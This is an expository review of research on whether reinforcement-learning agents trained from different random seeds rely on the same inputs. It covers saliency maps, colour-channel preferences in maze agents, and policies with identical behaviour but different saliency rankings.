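The researchers compared 50 agents per design at the end of training. Agents from the single-ball and distractor designs attended mostly to the first ball, while those from the dual design favoured the second. Agents from the distractor design also kept some attention on the second ball, although it had never given them any reward. R was 0.97 between the two designs with two balls (p = 0.01, 100 agents), so two agents from the same design were closer than two from different designs in 98.5% of comparisons. This is a better test than the Atari one because the algorithm and its settings stayed the same and only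 the rules for the second ball changed.

The speed of the game also affected attention. When Beylier and colleagues sped up the ball but not the paddles, the three agents they trained attended more to their own paddle than to the opponent's. A faster ball leaves less time to reach it, so it makes sense that the position of the agent's own paddle would matter more. Training these agents took about 4 million steps instead of 3 million.

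### Choosing between two balls

Beylier and colleagues tested whether agents went for the ball that received more of their attention. Both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of its paddle, so it could hit only one. The researchers gave 100 such trials to 20 agents from each design. The agents mostly hit the ball that had received more attention, and those from the distractor design still sometimes went for the useless ball. Swapping the colours of the two balls didn't change these preferences.

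The test links attention to behaviour across designs, but the designs themselves could explain the whole link, because the reward in the dual design draws both attention and hits towards the second ball. To tell whether the attention profile also explains differences between copies, we would need to know whether, within one design, agents that attend more to the second ball hit it more often. The paper doesn't report this.

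An earlier version of the study, a 2024 workshop paper, has a more revealing comparison of copies. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents for each of the three designs and concluded that successfully trained agents developed similar attention patterns. The agents were similar in each object's share of attention and in the combinations of objects that individual neurons responded to. Most of these neurons responded to the balls alone or to the balls and one of the paddles.

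Agents from the dual design also paid more attention to the displayed scores than the other agents. The researchers therefore repeated the choice test with different scores on the screen. Each of the 50 agents faced the same 100 trajectories with every combination of an opponent's score from 0 to 20 and an agent's score from 0 to 40. That makes 861 combinations and 86,100 trials per agent. The scores don't affect how the balls move, so any systematic change in an agent's choices must come from the display.

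The display influenced the choices of different copies in different ways. Some agents mostly hit the first ball until their own score neared 40 (the game ends at 41), then tended to switch to the second. Others changed their preference when the opponent's score passed 10. Beylier and colleagues grouped the agents by the similarity of these patterns and found five main clusters.

This intervention test on 50 seeds shows that copies can rely on the same object but respond to it differently. An attention profile would show the same share for the score display in two agents even if one responded to high numbers and the other to low ones.

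We should interpret the clusters with some caution, though. Before comparing the agents, the researchers standardised each one's results, which removes the size of the effect. An agent whose choices shifted from 50% to 52% could look the same as one that shifted from 10% to 90%. The clusters are also loose. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the correlation of their patterns, and the chosen cut-off allows distances of up to 1.1 within a cluster, so two members may have almost unrelated patterns. We therefore can't treat the five clusters as five distinct strategies. We also can't tell how much the differences affect play, because the paper doesn't relate them to the agents' scores.

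Underspecification is a plausible explanation. If hitting either ball is about equally good, a copy loses little by letting the display influence its choice, so different seeds could lead to different habits.

### Comparing whole maps

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared copies without grouping pixels into objects. They mainly wanted to know whether agents look at the same parts of the screen as human players, but first they checked whether the agents agreed with one another. They trained five PPO agents with different seeds for each of six Atari games and made saliency maps with the blur method. For each game, all the agents received the same 100 images, taken from one trained agent's play.

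Five agents form ten pairs, so there were 10 × 100 × 6 = 6,000 comparisons. For two maps P and Q, the researchers calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient:

CC(P, Q) = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P · σ_Q)

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation of the values in a map. The coefficient is 1 if one map is a rescaled version of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average coefficient was 0.924. Guo and colleagues considered the five maps consistent enough to average them for the rest of their analysis, so their later results describe the average of the copies rather than any individual copy.

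Two saliency maps can have a correlation of 0.924 and still differ in ways that would be obvious in an attention profile. Suppose each map has 256 locations and all the saliency is on two of them, the ball and the paddle. If one agent has 60% on the ball and 40% on the paddle, and the other has the reverse, the correlation between their maps is 0.92. It is this high despite a difference of 20 percentage points on each object because both maps are zero in the other 254 locations.

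An average over games and images can also hide pairs that agree much less. One of the six games was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agents never learned to identify the objects that matter, so high agreement there wouldn't show whether competent players agree. The researchers also used a version of the games that always carries out the chosen action, which removes one source of randomness and makes agreement more likely.

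In the same paper, Guo and colleagues show that changing a setting can move attention considerably. They varied the discount factor in Breakout. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, which affects the reward soon, while agents with 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left, which matters much later. Agents with the usual 0.99 attended to both. This fits Beylier's experiments, where copies with the same settings have similar profiles and changing the settings shifts those profiles.

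### What could make copies look alike

The similarity between copies appears across different methods and games. Beylier and colleagues also found the separation between algorithms when they used other saliency methods, with five agents per algorithm. But several features of these studies may make copies look more similar than their policies are.

Coarse object labels can hide differences between copies. Two DQN copies could watch gaps at opposite ends of the Breakout wall and still have the same share of attention on the bricks. Ms. Pacman has the highest R of the four games, but its list of objects leaves out the dots that the player eats for points, so the profile can't show whether copies differ in how they use the dots.

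Averaging over observations can also hide differences between copies. Suppose that one copy puts 80% of its attention on the ball when it approaches and 40% when it moves away, while another copy does the opposite. If the ball approaches in half of the frames, both copies average 60%, although they attend to it most at different times. Comparing the copies frame by frame, as Guo and colleagues did, would reveal the difference.

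Some of the agreement may also come from the images rather than from training. Atari images consist of a few bright shapes on a plain background, and even an untrained network responds more strongly to the shapes. Guo and colleagues found that the maps of untrained agents already had a correlation of 0.170 with human attention, compared with 0.320 after training. In the custom Pong, doubling the size of the ball increased the attention it received even before training. Two copies could therefore have similar maps because similar networks are processing the same images. To measure how much of the 0.924 is due to learning, we would need the correlation between untrained copies, which Guo's paper doesn't give.

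Some of the conclusions apply only to successful agents. The 2024 paper by Beylier and colleagues states this, but it doesn't explain why one of its averages covers 47 agents instead of 50. Leaving out failed runs makes sense for testing whether equally good policies can rely on different inputs, but it is misleading for predicting what the next training run will produce, because a copy may fail because it attends to the wrong object.

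The first two of these effects hide differences in how copies use the screen, so copies may differ more than the results indicate. Even so, the large differences, such as whether a copy watched the bricks or which ball it followed, depended much more on the algorithm and the reward than on the seed.

### Agents with built-in attention

Agents with built-in attention would seem simpler to compare, since the network calculates the attention weights itself and nobody has to choose a saliency method. Beylier and colleagues mention three such agents from 2019, by Mott and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues, and Annasamy and Sycara. A brief search found no study that compares the built-in attention of reinforcement-learning agents trained from different seeds, though one may exist.

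More recent work doesn't always fill the gap, even when the agents have suitable networks. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) covers five types of agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. One type used a Transformer, a network built around attention layers. But the paper analyses it with LRP and another external saliency method, Grad-CAM, instead of its attention weights, and reports no repeated seeds. The Grad-CAM maps covered 35.2% of the image for the Transformer agent and 31.5% for an ordinary PPO agent. Without copies of each agent trained from different seeds, we can't tell whether this difference comes from the design or the seed.

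The closest comparison comes from text classifiers. Jain and Wallace had compared a model's normal attention weights with very different ones they constructed deliberately. In response, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) trained eight models with different initial weights to measure how much attention normally varies. On SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the models' attention was surprisingly similar across seeds. On a diabetes dataset, it was fairly arbitrary for texts in the negative class.

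These are supervised classifiers, so the results don't transfer directly to agents that generate their own data. But the same type of network was stable on one dataset and unstable for part of another, so agreement between copies of a game-playing agent might also depend on the game. An average over several games, such as the 0.924, would not show this variation.

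## When two inputs carry the same information, does the seed decide which is used?

Whether agents trained from different seeds rely on the same inputs may depend on how many ways there are to solve the task. In the toy Pong example, every mixture of the two cues earned the same points, so something other than the reward must determine which mixture an agent uses. The random initial weights are an obvious candidate.

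### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how this could happen. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose that both inputs always have the same value x, and that the correct output is also x. Any two weights that add up to 1 then solve the task perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a small step size η, the changes are

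Δw₁ = Δw₂ = −η (w₁ + w₂ − 1) x²

Both weights change by the same amount at each step, so the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.2) ends at (0.3, 0.7). The two models give identical answers as long as the inputs agree, but the first gets 70% of its output from x₁ and the second gets 30%. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes how, in linear regression generally, gradient descent doesn't change the part of the initial weights that has no effect on the model's outputs on the training data.

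The result is different if one input is stronger. Let x₂ be twice x₁, with x₁ still the correct output. The weight w₂ now changes twice as fast as w₁, so a run that starts at zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), and x₂ supplies 80% of the output. Small random starting weights barely change this share. It is 77% from (0.03, −0.01) and 82% from (−0.02, 0.02), so every seed leads to relying mainly on x₂. This requires small initial weights, since starting weights ten times as large would give shares of 52% and 104% (in the second case, x₁ subtracts 4%).

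This model illustrates the idea, but it isn't evidence about deep reinforcement-learning agents because it has a single layer, takes no actions and doesn't generate its own data.

Networks with more layers can amplify the initial difference as well as preserve it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Modality Competition* for a simplified classifier that receives two kinds of input, such as images and text, and processes each with its own neurons. For each class, one input almost always starts with a slight advantage because its features happen to match the initial weights better. The network learns to use that input, while its response to the other stays close to its starting level.

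The advantage grows because the network learns faster from an input it already responds to. In the simplest case covered by the proof, the response grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. If two responses start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second will have reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% lead becomes a tenfold lead. According to Huang and colleagues, a stronger signal improves an input's chances, but the weaker input can still win with some seeds. The inputs also compete separately for each class, so one network could end up using images for some classes and text for others.

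According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), when the weights start near zero, the statistics of the dataset determine which sensor a network learns to use first, and this isn't necessarily the sensor that reduces the error most. In theory, then, networks trained from different seeds could either split between two cues or all favour the same one.

### Yellow lines and yellow gems

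The best evidence on reinforcement-learning agents comes from a maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random in each maze. The agent could identify the line by either its colour or its shape. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

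Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent followed colour instead of shape. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They also report that the behaviour was consistent across several training seeds, which would suggest that the seed doesn't matter here.

But the agent often couldn't see the line. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that this made lines disappear in about half of the mazes, but gems in only about 20%. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the original line.

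Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version of the game. They drew new objects in pure colours, used only 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends and ended a test episode as soon as the agent reached either object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

### A hundred copies face the same choice

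In the first experiment, they trained 100 copies to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Each copy's seed determined its initial weights and training mazes. They tested every copy on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded how often it reached each object first. To check that the agents were still competent, they also measured average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

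An agent can step on an object by accident on its way to another. When the researchers made one object invisible, an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of each percentage is at most 1.6 points, so large differences between copies can't be due to luck during testing.

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most copies strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. Several had no preference but still navigated competently. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same 100 copies again. This time many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most copies in both groups remained competent. With a blue line, some copies became less competent.

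The seed therefore determined which object a copy pursued, but this was obvious only with the green line. If the researchers had stopped testing after the red line, the 100 copies would mostly have seemed to follow colour.

### Which colour channel?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to how computers store colours. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background appears identically in the red and green channels. This is close to the case of x₁ = x₂. An agent can find the line through either channel, and both work equally well in the training task.

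The test objects separate the channels. On a black background, this is where each of them is visible:

| Choice | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | both | gem only |
| Green line or yellow gem | gem only | both |
| Red line or green line | red line only | green line only |

An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line, so it should go to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the copies that preferred the green line had learned to use the green channel. But the gem is just as bright as the line in that channel, so something else, such as the object's shape or size, must also affect the choice.

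A choice between a red line and a green line avoids this problem, because the lines have the same shape and each appears in only one channel. The researchers trained another 100 copies on black backgrounds and gave them this choice. The copies split roughly evenly between the two colours, though many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Those that preferred the red line also became somewhat less competent, unlike those that preferred the green one. The researchers suspect that the colours of the walls or the mouse caused this difference.

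If the explanation is right, copies that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, because the red line is invisible in the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 copies and found that one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One copy, Agent-8894 (the number is its seed), preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel wouldn't have seen the red line, so the researchers think this copy may have learned to recognise the shape as well.

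The background textures in the first experiment also matter because they aren't evenly distributed across the three channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. With black backgrounds, the results for the red line and the green line against the yellow gem were much more alike. The asymmetry also disappeared with grey backgrounds, although the agents lost more of their competence. The strong preference for the gem over the red line in the first experiment therefore seems to have depended partly on the background textures. In the two-weight model, the textures may have made one of the cues stronger.

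One result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 copies to reach a red line, which on a black background is visible only in the red channel. They expected these copies to behave alike because there was only one channel to use. But when the copies had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers don't know why.

Both of these objects are visible in the red channel, so shape may have drawn some copies to the line. The yellow line also appears in the green channel, where the training goal never appeared, and this may have led other copies to avoid it. Another test hints at this kind of avoidance. Copies trained on the red line chose it over a green or blue line more than 80% of the time. Accidental steps usually keep the rate lower than that, so these copies may have been avoiding the other line. The researchers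 suggest that the agents may have treated green and blue lines as walls.

All of this evidence about channels comes from choices between objects. A more direct test would be to blank out one channel at a time and see which copies fail to find their way. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the training mazes, because the seed changed both.

### Rare outliers

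For their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 copies to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. They tested each copy on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair. They then searched the results for unusual agents and listed ten:

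- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference for the white line over a yellow one. The two lines differ only in the blue channel, which these copies seem to have ignored.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preferences and was highly competent in every test.
- Agent-9986 had no colour preferences either, but was much less competent when the objects appeared in only one channel.
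- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel. It also had a strong preference for purple lines.
- Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both strongly preferred blue lines, but only Agent-1278 failed when it had to choose between red and green.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines, although a white line was what it had learned to reach.
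- Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan.

We should expect some odd results from a search through 11,264 numbers. Agent-6406's circular preferences are probably an example, since all the percentages were between 45% and 50%, and the researchers attribute the result to chance. But luck during testing can't explain a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes, such as Agent-439's. That preference seems to have really come from its training run, and an experiment with only a few copies would almost certainly have missed it.

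One case in 512 is too few to estimate how common such agents are. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. The researchers also decided which behaviours were unusual after seeing the results, so the rate applies only to this behaviour, not to outliers in general.

### An arm that doesn't need to look at the buttons

In the maze, copies split between two almost identical cues. Beylier and colleagues studied a task whose redundant cues were very different from each other. Their agents controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints. The arm faced a screen and four coloured buttons, and the colour of the screen showed which button to press. The agent had four seconds for each press, and each episode had ten presses.

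The agents received images and proprioception (body sense). These inputs partly overlap as long as the buttons stay in the same place. An agent has to look at the screen to find out which button to press, but it can then press that button without looking at it, by moving the arm to a posture it has learned.

The agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision, although vision gained importance during training. It's unclear how many seeds this finding covers. According to the main text, the researchers trained three agents for each task, but the caption of the training-curve figure gives averages over ten.

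To test whether the fixed buttons were responsible, Beylier and colleagues compared ten agents trained with fixed buttons to ten trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random during training. After 50 million steps, the agents trained with moving buttons paid significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009). The researchers call the test a paired t-test, but the reported values match an unpaired test with 20 agents.

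Agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons than agents trained with fixed buttons, by an average of 1.31 standard deviations. If attention is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen agent from the first group would pay more attention to the buttons than one from the second about 82% of the time. The training condition therefore changed the general tendency, but agents trained in the same condition still varied.

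The greater attention to the buttons in agents trained with moving buttons might reflect unfinished learning rather than a policy that uses vision well. These agents scored −4.5 on average, with a spread of 12.0, so most of them probably hadn't mastered the task. Agents trained with fixed buttons averaged 76.4, with a spread of only 0.25. When the researchers repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the difference in attention was in the same direction, but they considered the test inconclusive (p > 0.01).

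The agents don't favor proprioception in every task, either. In another task, the same kind of arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception rose while the agents were learning to reach the joystick. Once the reward depended on getting the car into the parking space, attention shifted to vision, which ended up with the larger share. Proprioception can't replace vision in this task because it carries no information about where the car is.

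### Why copies split in one task and lean the same way in another

The results most likely differ because some pairs of cues are more similar than others. On a black background, the red and green channels contain the same picture of the yellow line, so neither is much easier to learn from. Small differences in the initial weights or training mazes can then determine which channel the agent uses. Proprioception and vision are much less alike, because the agent receives its joint angles directly as numbers but has to learn to find a button in an image. If proprioception is easier to learn from whatever the seed, agents trained from different seeds will usually develop the same preference.

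In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022), Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this distinction on image and video classifiers with two inputs. They measured a network's relative loss in accuracy when they cut off the information from each input, then subtracted one loss from the other. The result is near 1 or −1 if the network relies on only one input and near 0 if it relies on both equally.

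When Wu and colleagues gave networks two copies of the same input, many still relied mostly on one copy. The favoured copy varied from run to run, and the average imbalance was about 0. When the two inputs were different, the networks tended to rely more on the same one. The average imbalance was about 0.3 for coloured digits, 0.1 for front and rear views of objects, and 0.4 for videos of hand gestures. Some of the variation between runs may have come from the learning rate, which the researchers also varied. They trained 80 networks on the digits, 27 on the objects and 60 on the gestures, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few runs.

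Networks can share a strong tendency to use one input, as they did in the digit task. Each example paired a grey image with a coloured one, and in training the colour was closely linked to the digit. Wu and colleagues trained three networks with the same learning rate and tested them on images in which this link was weak. Networks trained on the grey images alone reached 99% accuracy, but these three averaged only 45%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, so all three must have relied heavily on colour.

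Langosco and colleagues found a similar tendency in the platform game CoinRun. During training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running to the right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, which may explain why this behaviour was consistent across seeds. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. As with the moving buttons, changing the training task so that the cues no longer always matched affected which one the agents used.

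The answer also depends on how finely the inputs are divided. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three types of image classifier on data in which several cues were equally informative. All three relied on the cues in a similar order, and colour was a particularly strong cue. Most of the maze agents that chose between a red line and a yellow gem also seemed to rely on colour more than shape, but the other tests showed that they differed in which colour channels they used.

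Some of the contrast between the maze and the arm may come from how the researchers measured reliance. In the maze, an agent has to go to one object or the other, so a small difference in reliance can lead to a large difference in behaviour. Suppose one agent gives the red channel a weight of 0.52 and the green channel 0.48, while another has the reverse. If each agent heads for the object that produces the stronger signal, one will always choose the red line and the other the green line, even though their attention profiles are almost identical.

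The arm experiment compares average attention between two training conditions, which can hide differences between individual copies. A test more like the one in the maze would train many copies with fixed buttons, then move the buttons and record where each copy presses. A copy that relies on a learned posture would press where the button used to be, while one that looks at the buttons would press them in their new positions.

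## Can agents that behave identically rely on different inputs?

In the mazes, copies went to different objects, which showed that they relied on different cues. Agents might also behave identically at every step and still use their inputs differently. This would be a strict form of the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform or behave alike but use their inputs differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the effect after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

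A statistician who wants to predict something from five of 30 measured variables can choose the five in about 140,000 ways. According to Breiman, many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. In his example of three such equations, only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another, so which variables seem to matter depends on the equation. Breiman also once trained a small neural network 100 times with new random initial weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

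Models with the same error rate can be wrong about different cases. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Average accuracy was about 86%, and the standard deviation within a pool was at most half a percentage point. Yet for up to about half of the test photographs, at least two of the near-best classifiers in a pool disagreed. If models like these use different inputs, it may simply be because they behave differently, so a test of the strict form of the question has to start with models that behave identically.

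### From success rates to Markov chains

A researcher can easily check whether two classifiers behave identically by giving them the same images and comparing their answers. This is harder with agents because their results vary by chance. A taxi agent that completes 90% of its trips on average might complete 17 out of 20 in one test and 19 in the next, since passengers appear in random places. Two agents can also have the same success rate but drive different routes. Watching them for longer helps, but it can't prove that they behave identically. If two agents act differently only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 episodes won't include it.

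Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, avoid this problem by working out everything that could happen. They need a formal model of the environment that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. They also need a deterministic policy π that depends only on the current state. Combining the two leaves no choices open:

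P_π(s, s′) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. A program builds it from the starting state. It looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. If two policies have identical chains, no amount of observation in that environment could tell them apart. Their actions must also be the same, except where two actions have the same effect, such as driving into either of two walls in a corner.

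They use a program from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) that connects trained policies to Storm, a model checker that calculates exact probabilities in such chains. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The chain for a trained policy has 14 states and 34 transitions, and the probability of falling into the water is 0.18. An estimate of that probability from 100 simulated crossings would typically have been off by about four percentage points.

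A policy usually visits only a small part of its environment, so the chains stay small. A taxi task with two jobs has 8,576 states, but the chain for one trained policy has only 252. The method still only works in small environments. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the model checker failed on a chain with about three million states. To include the Atari game *James Bond*, the COOL-MC researchers reduced its screen to three rows of six pixels. For agents that see four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, the full chain would be too large to build this way.

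### A hundred copies of one taxi policy

Gross, Betten and Spieker tested the idea on a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The first passenger's location and destination are fixed, and those of later passengers are random. The agent receives ten numbers: the x and y coordinates of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, the number of jobs done and a value called "done".

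The researchers first had Storm calculate an optimal policy and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks with different seeds to imitate these actions, and built a Markov chain for each network. The networks fell into ten behavioural classes. The 82 policies in the largest class all had the same chain and completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 had learned from the same data but did not complete the jobs reliably, and some never completed all five.

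For each of the 82 policies, Gross and colleagues calculated the gradient for each input, combined the gradients across all states in the dataset and ranked the ten inputs. The rankings weren't all the same, so they conclude that the Rashomon effect exists in sequential decision-making.

Their table lists 21 policies that share nine rankings. They say they left out policies with unique rankings to save space. If the table includes every policy that shares a ranking with another, the remaining 61 each have their own, so the 82 policies that drive identically have 70 different rankings.

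### How different are the rankings?

That number sounds large, but any swap of neighbouring inputs creates a new ranking. These are the rankings of four of the 21 policies:

| Input | Policy 15 | Policy 41 | Policy 4 | Policy 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| done | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fuel | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| taxi, x | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| taxi, y | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| passenger on board | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| destination, y | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
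| jobs done | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| passenger location, y | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| destination, x | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| passenger location, x | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Policies 15 and 41 count as different, but their squared rank differences add up to only 12. With ten inputs, that gives a Spearman's rank correlation of 1 − 6 × 12/990 = 0.93. Even policies 4 and 14, which are as far apart as any pair among the 21, have a correlation of 0.85.

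Most of this agreement arises because the same five inputs rank highest in all 21 policies, with "done" always first and "passenger on board" always fifth. Only places 2 to 4 and 6 to 10 vary. Shuffling the inputs at random within those two groups would give an average correlation of 0.85, which is the correlation of the least similar pair. The order within the groups is therefore also more alike than expected by chance.

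The 61 omitted policies may differ more. A ranking that two or three networks share is probably typical, and unusual rankings would be missing from the table. We also don't know how large the differences in saliency are, because the paper gives only the ranks.

Under the definition, two policies with identical chains show the effect if their saliency rankings differ at all. With raw gradients instead of ranks, almost any two networks would qualify, because their gradients would almost never match exactly. The experiment therefore shows that policies with identical behaviour can have different saliency rankings, but the policies in the table don't differ much in what they appear to rely on.

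### An input that hardly changes

The input "done" is at the top of every ranking, which is odd. The paper doesn't define it, but it is presumably a flag that switches from 0 to 1 when the work is finished. If so, it would stay at 0 whenever the taxi still has to decide where to drive, so it couldn't help the agent choose an action.

The gradient can still be large, because it describes how the output would change if the flag changed. If an input never varies in the training data, the data don't determine this gradient. In the two-weight model described earlier, for example, w₂ keeps its random initial value if x₂ is always 0. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that, under a mild assumption, a model can be constructed that has the same loss on the data as the original but closely reproduces almost any chosen gradient map. This is possible because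 the gradient can be changed in directions in which the data don't vary. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues propose that a saliency map can be meaningful only if it follows the directions in which the data do vary. In their experiments on images, raw gradients followed these directions less closely than several other methods did.

But random initial weights alone would be unlikely to put the same input first in all 21 policies. Two other explanations seem more likely. First, the training data cover every state in the model, which may include finished states where the flag is 1. If the recorded action is different in those states, the networks would have learned a sharp response to the flag. Second, the scale of the inputs could affect the ranking. A gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change, which is the flag's entire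 range but perhaps only a tenth of the fuel level's range. If one unit of fuel changes the output by 0.3 and the flag changes it by 0.8, the flag ranks higher, even though going from an empty tank to a full one would change the output by about 3.

An intervention test could show how much the flag affects the taxi's driving. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) cut all the connections from one input to the rest of a network, then run the model checker again. If the probability of running out of fuel stays the same, that input doesn't affect this risk. When the flag is 0, we can predict the result without running the test. The network multiplies the flag's value by a weight, and the product is zero, so cutting the flag's connections can't change the action. The input that ranks first in every policy may therefore have no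 influence on how the taxi drives.

### Adding more jobs

Gross, Betten and Spieker then tested whether policies that behave identically still do so under a distribution shift, when agents meet situations that differ from those in training. They took five policies that had the same chain for five jobs but different rankings, and increased the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

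| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best permitted actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These probabilities are exact, so the differences can't be due to chance in testing. At seven jobs, one policy always succeeds and two always fail, even though all three behave identically on five. This is probably because the longer task leads to states in which the taxi has already done five or more jobs and still has to choose an action. Training on five jobs did nothing to make the networks choose the same actions in those states.

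The study doesn't show that saliency could have predicted which policies would fail. All five policies had different rankings, so there was no comparison with policies that shared a ranking. Policies 5, 15 and 50 in the first table, for example, have the same ranking. If their performance had also diverged at seven jobs, the ranking would have been a poor predictor of the difference.

The published numbers are weak evidence for this if the labels refer to the same policies in both tables, which the paper doesn't say. In that case, the rankings for policies 4 and 5 differ only in the order of the taxi's x and y positions (a correlation of 0.99), but policy 4 completes seven jobs with probability 0.176 and policy 5 with probability 0.94.

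The last two rows of the table combine the five policies. In the majority vote, the taxi takes the action that most of them choose. With six or seven jobs, this works better than picking one of the five policies at random, but with eight jobs the vote never succeeds, while a random pick would succeed 4.6% of the time. The other policies must at some point outvote policy 2 when its action is the right one.

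For the final row, the researchers permitted any action that at least one of the five policies would choose, and the model checker found the best way to use these actions, which always completed all ten jobs. This is a best case, since the model checker knows the environment and can plan ahead. A taxi choosing among the permitted actions without that knowledge might do much worse. Restricting the actions does mean that model checking takes less computation, because the reduced model has 6,209 states instead of 72,064 and still contains an optimal policy.

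### Imitation is not reinforcement learning

The main limit of the taxi experiment is that its policies learned by copying one expert from a shared dataset, not by reinforcement. This explains why 82 of them could behave identically, since every network that reproduced the expert's actions along the way would have the same chain.

Agents that learn from their own rewards have no such model to copy. A taxi can take any of ten equally short routes to a passenger three blocks north and two blocks east. Two copies might learn different routes and earn the same reward, but their chains would differ. Identical behaviour is probably much rarer among such agents, and those that do match will have learned from different experience. The taxi results don't show how similar their saliency would be.

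Gross and colleagues suggest two ways to get closer to reinforcement learning. Researchers could train several agents on the same fixed recording of play, or take one trained agent and remove connections without changing its behaviour. But versions made the second way wouldn't be independent copies, because they would all come from a single training run.

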